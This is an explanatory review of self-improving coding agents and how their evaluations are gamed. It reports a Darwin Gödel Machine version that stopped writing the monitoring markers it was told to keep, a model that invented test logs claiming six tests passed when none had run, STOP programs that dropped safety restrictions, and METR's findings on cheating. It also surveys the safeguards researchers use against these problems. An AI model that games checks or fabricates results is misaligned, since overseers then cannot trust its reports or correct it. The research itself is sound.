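As evidence for a threshold, they point out that self-improvement in current systems soon levels off and depends on outside tests. Hyperagents did level off, but that could be because its tasks were fixed and its model was frozen, rather than because it lacked introspection. The dependence on outside tests also seems weaker than they suggest, since Ren and colleagues' ELITE improved coding agents without scoring them on programming tasks, although it still checked that each new agent ran.

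They also distinguish weak self-improvement, in which a system gets better within a fixed method, from strong self-improvement, in which the method itself gets better and may start an unbounded feedback loop. They think no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form. The experiment with the transferred meta agents suggests that the definition of strong self-improvement combines two separate things, a better method and an unbounded feedback loop. The method for improving agents got better by a wide margin and in all five runs, but progress still levelled off.

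## Did self-rewriting agents tamper with their own tests?

In at least one published experiment, a self-rewriting agent got a perfect score by disabling the check that measured its performance. The researchers had told it not to change the part of its code that the check relied on.

The reported case of tampering comes from a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM). In the maze experiments, researchers supplied a tile that raised the reward. Here, nobody deliberately added a way to tamper, but part of the measurement depended on code that the agent could edit, so a way was not hard to find. The researchers describe one case in detail but give no rate, so it is unclear how common such behaviour is.

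### An agent that invented its test results

Zhang and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind the DGM's agents, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. This happened when the record of its earlier work grew very long. In one example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them. The false log became part of the text it worked from, so the model later treated its code as tested.

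Sakana AI describes these false logs as the DGM hacking its reward function, which seems too broad. In the main runs, tasks were scored by hidden tests outside the agent, so an invented log could mislead the agent but not raise its score. Tampering became possible when the researchers started to score the agent on the false logs.

The DGM ran for 150 iterations with the new goal of stopping the invented tool use. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks, each worth up to 2 points. An agent earned the first point if the log contained no invented tool use. If it earned that point, it got the second if the model used a tool in every call. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

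To detect made-up tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code write markers into the log whenever the model actually used a tool. A model that imitated earlier log entries would copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. The researchers hid the checking program from the agents, but the code that wrote the markers was part of the code an agent could rewrite.

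Version 96 scored 1.67, or five of the six possible points. Its ancestors had first improved the logging and then tried several remedies, such as deleting descriptions of tool calls that had never taken place. Zhang and colleagues say that this version reduced the problem to some extent without gaming the score. Deleting the invented text was a real remedy because it kept false results out of the agent's later work, but it could also remove what the checking program searched for.

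Version 114 reached the maximum score of 2.0 after only two modifications, without solving the problem. It had stopped writing the markers, despite the instruction not to change them, so the model had none to copy and the checking program found none in its invented calls. A comment in the new code describes the edit as a switch to a structured format.

A search that returned its highest scorer would have returned version 114. The researchers caught the problem because the archive records every change to the code. They also report that agents gamed the score more often when the checking program was visible to them, but give no rate for either condition.

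Zhang and colleagues write in their safety discussion that they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the generated agents. They monitored the agents' performance and code changes, and ran everything in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with time limits and restricted network access. Monitoring performance would not expose an edit like version 114's, because that version's score looked excellent. The finding therefore depends on how carefully people read the code.

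### Does tampering require a plan?

In Ring and Orseau's delusion-box argument, an agent tampers because it predicts that doing so will bring more reward. A self-rewriting coding agent can end up tampering without planning to. A foundation model proposes edits and the search favours versions that score well, so the search will tend to keep an edit that weakens the test, whatever the reason for the edit.

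Zelikman and colleagues measured how often models proposed one kind of unsafe change, before any selection took place. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote 10,000 new versions of STOP's improver, and 0.42% of GPT-4's versions and 0.12% of GPT-3.5's dropped a safety restriction. Adding a warning made no significant difference. Even a low rate can matter in a long search. If 0.42% of edits weakened a test, a run of 150 independent edits would have a 47% chance of including at least one such edit.

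In STOP, Zelikman and colleagues limited how often an improver could call the model and test its solutions, but at first did not strictly enforce the limits. Most of the early programs stayed within them. Those that exceeded them performed better, so the system selected them as improvements.

Another STOP case looks like an accident. The researchers calculated accuracy by comparing a list of predictions with a list of correct answers. One generated program returned its predictions in an array of the wrong shape, which produced an accuracy of over 1,000%. This can happen when the software compares every prediction with every answer. With 100 questions, that makes 10,000 comparisons. If half of them match by chance, dividing by 100 gives an "accuracy" of 5,000%, so a program that only guessed could win the search.

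Selection explains version 114 less well. The model introduced the tampering in a single edit, after only one earlier modification, so the search had little time to build it up from smaller changes. Selection can still explain why such a version would survive.

Showing agents the checking program must also have had its effect mainly through the edits the model suggested, because the search rewards successful tampering equally whether or not the agent can see the check. The model may have worked out what would satisfy the check, which would be a short piece of planning within one edit. Or it may have been more likely to change code it could see. The published results don't show which explanation is right, and Zelikman and colleagues call a model's "intent" ill-defined.

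A better test would record every proposed edit before scoring it. Researchers could then measure what proportion of edits weaken the check, both with the checking program visible and with it hidden, and compare that with the proportion among the versions the search favours. Nobody appears to have reported such an experiment for the DGM.

Agents that cannot edit themselves also game tests. The nonprofit research group METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same scaffold. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR estimated that the model could handle tasks 11.3 hours long if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours long if it counted as success.

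Self-rewriting is therefore not the only source of the problem, since a model may already tend to game tests. But self-rewriting can make the behaviour permanent, because an edit that weakens a check becomes part of the agent's code and passes to its descendants, whereas cheating on one task affects only that task's result.

### Keeping the test out of reach

The simplest safeguard is to keep the evaluator outside the code that agents can edit. Zhang and colleagues did this, but version 114 defeated the safeguard by changing the evaluator's input. A stronger safeguard would have the sandbox record each real tool call, so that the evidence also came from outside the agent.

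*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two ways of gaming an evaluation. An agent may put its effort into whatever a fixed test measures and neglect the rest, a problem designers can reduce by measuring more. A more capable agent may instead make its outputs harder to assess, without touching the evaluator's code. The paper conjectures that such an agent could weaken the evaluation faster than people can improve it. Version 114 is a crude example of the second, since it left the checking program intact but removed the traces that program needed.

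In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues suggest giving a self-improving system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. They also suggest adding safety properties to the score, so that the search would make agents safer. The experiment on invented tool use was a first trial of the second idea. It partly remedied the problem, but it also showed that agents can game a safety score like any other score.

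Hyperagents keeps the scoring outside the code that agents can edit, even in the side experiment where they could edit the rule for picking parents. The agents ran in containers without general internet access, and the researchers published logs of their prompts, tool calls, code changes and failures.

The agents also had no access to the final test tasks. Zhang and colleagues point out that this prevents the test answers from leaking but does not stop agents from gaming the training score. A separate test can reveal afterwards that a gain was not real, but by then the search may have used its whole budget on such gains.

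The researchers raise two further problems in their safety discussion. A search will optimise for any bias in its benchmark, so an agent that learns to predict human reviewers' decisions on papers may reproduce and amplify those reviewers' prejudices. Self-modifying systems might also eventually change faster than people can audit them. The researchers caught version 114 by reading the code changes, and this safeguard would be weaker if people couldn't keep up with the changes.

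When no automatic test exists, researchers often use a language model to judge results. Ren and colleagues warn in their survey of self-improving agents that a system will probably learn the judge's biases if the same judge both guides the search and scores the final result. They recommend using a different judge for the final score, such as a more capable model or one with different criteria. This makes the reported score more trustworthy, but the original judge still guides the search.

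### Letting the evaluator change

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and let the evaluator improve during the search. They named the system after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do. The system builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search method. Each version in its archive contains agents that do tasks, agents that evaluate the results, and a meta agent that edits all of them.

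The system divides the search into periods called epochs:

1. During an epoch, one frozen evaluator judges all the work, so every agent faces the same standard.
2. The search meanwhile produces new evaluators and scores them on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with known answers. For paper review, the anchor consists of human decisions to accept or reject papers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator takes over only if it beats the current one on the anchor. In a tie, the current one stays.
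4. After a replacement, the system erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, so that it never mixes two standards.

The comparison uses a cautious estimate of each evaluator's accuracy, a low percentile of the plausible values. At the 5th percentile, an evaluator that is right on 8 of 10 examples gets about 0.53, while one that is right on 75 of 100 gets about 0.67. The second ranks higher despite its lower raw accuracy because luck could more easily explain the first result.

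Iacob and colleagues also prove that if each estimate is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's true score on the anchor, a new evaluator can be at most $2\eta$ worse than the one it replaces. The worst case occurs when the estimate is too high by $\eta$ for the new evaluator and too low by $\eta$ for the old one. With $\eta=0.03$, the loss is at most 0.06 per replacement.

The agents cannot change the scoring program that runs these comparisons. The system also keeps the data that the meta agent can see separate from the data used to select which versions survive, which makes it harder for the meta agent to tailor an edit to the selection examples.

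On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software tasks, the system's best coding agent solved 82.1% of the held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a similar search with fixed evaluators. Both used GPT-6 Astra. The result comes from only one search of each kind. The scores measure performance, so they do not show whether changing the evaluator reduced tampering.

The paper-review experiment is more relevant to the problem of a faulty judge. A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. An anchor of human papers cannot reveal this bias, because a reviewer can judge those papers well and still be too lenient with AI-written ones.

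Iacob and colleagues therefore collected the AI-written papers that each replaced reviewer had accepted, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The new objective was

$$Q_P=\tfrac12\,p_+ +\tfrac14\,p_- +\tfrac14\,r_P,$$

where $p_+$ is the reviewer's accuracy on human papers that conferences accepted, $p_-$ is its accuracy on those they rejected, and $r_P$ is the share of the collected AI papers that it rejects. A reviewer with 80% accuracy on both kinds of human paper that rejects 20% of the AI papers scores 0.65. If it rejected 80% of them with the same accuracy, it would score 0.80.

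The resulting reviewer accepted 29% to 31% of the AI-written papers and 32% of the human ones, with 80% accuracy on the human papers. This removed the difference in acceptance rates but made the reviewer strict with both groups. Conferences had accepted half of the human papers, and the figures imply that the reviewer rejected about 19 of every 50 of those accepted papers.

The objective also counts every AI paper in the collection as deserving rejection, although no human expert had judged any of them. Equal acceptance rates indicate fairness only if the two groups of papers are equally good.

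The same uncertainty affects the results for the agents that wrote papers. With similar resources for search, the average acceptance rate from a panel of four automated reviewers rose from 21.8% with fixed evaluators to 38.8% with changing ones. But individual reviewers' acceptance rates for the same agent's papers ranged from 2% to 81%, and one reviewer came from the system under test. The agents may have produced better papers, or papers that automated reviewers were more likely to accept.

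Checking evaluators against known answers guards against some of these errors, but how well it works depends on the quality of the answers. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that a weak or biased set of answers would let the evaluators drift from one epoch to the next, and that the human decisions and grades they used are imperfect.
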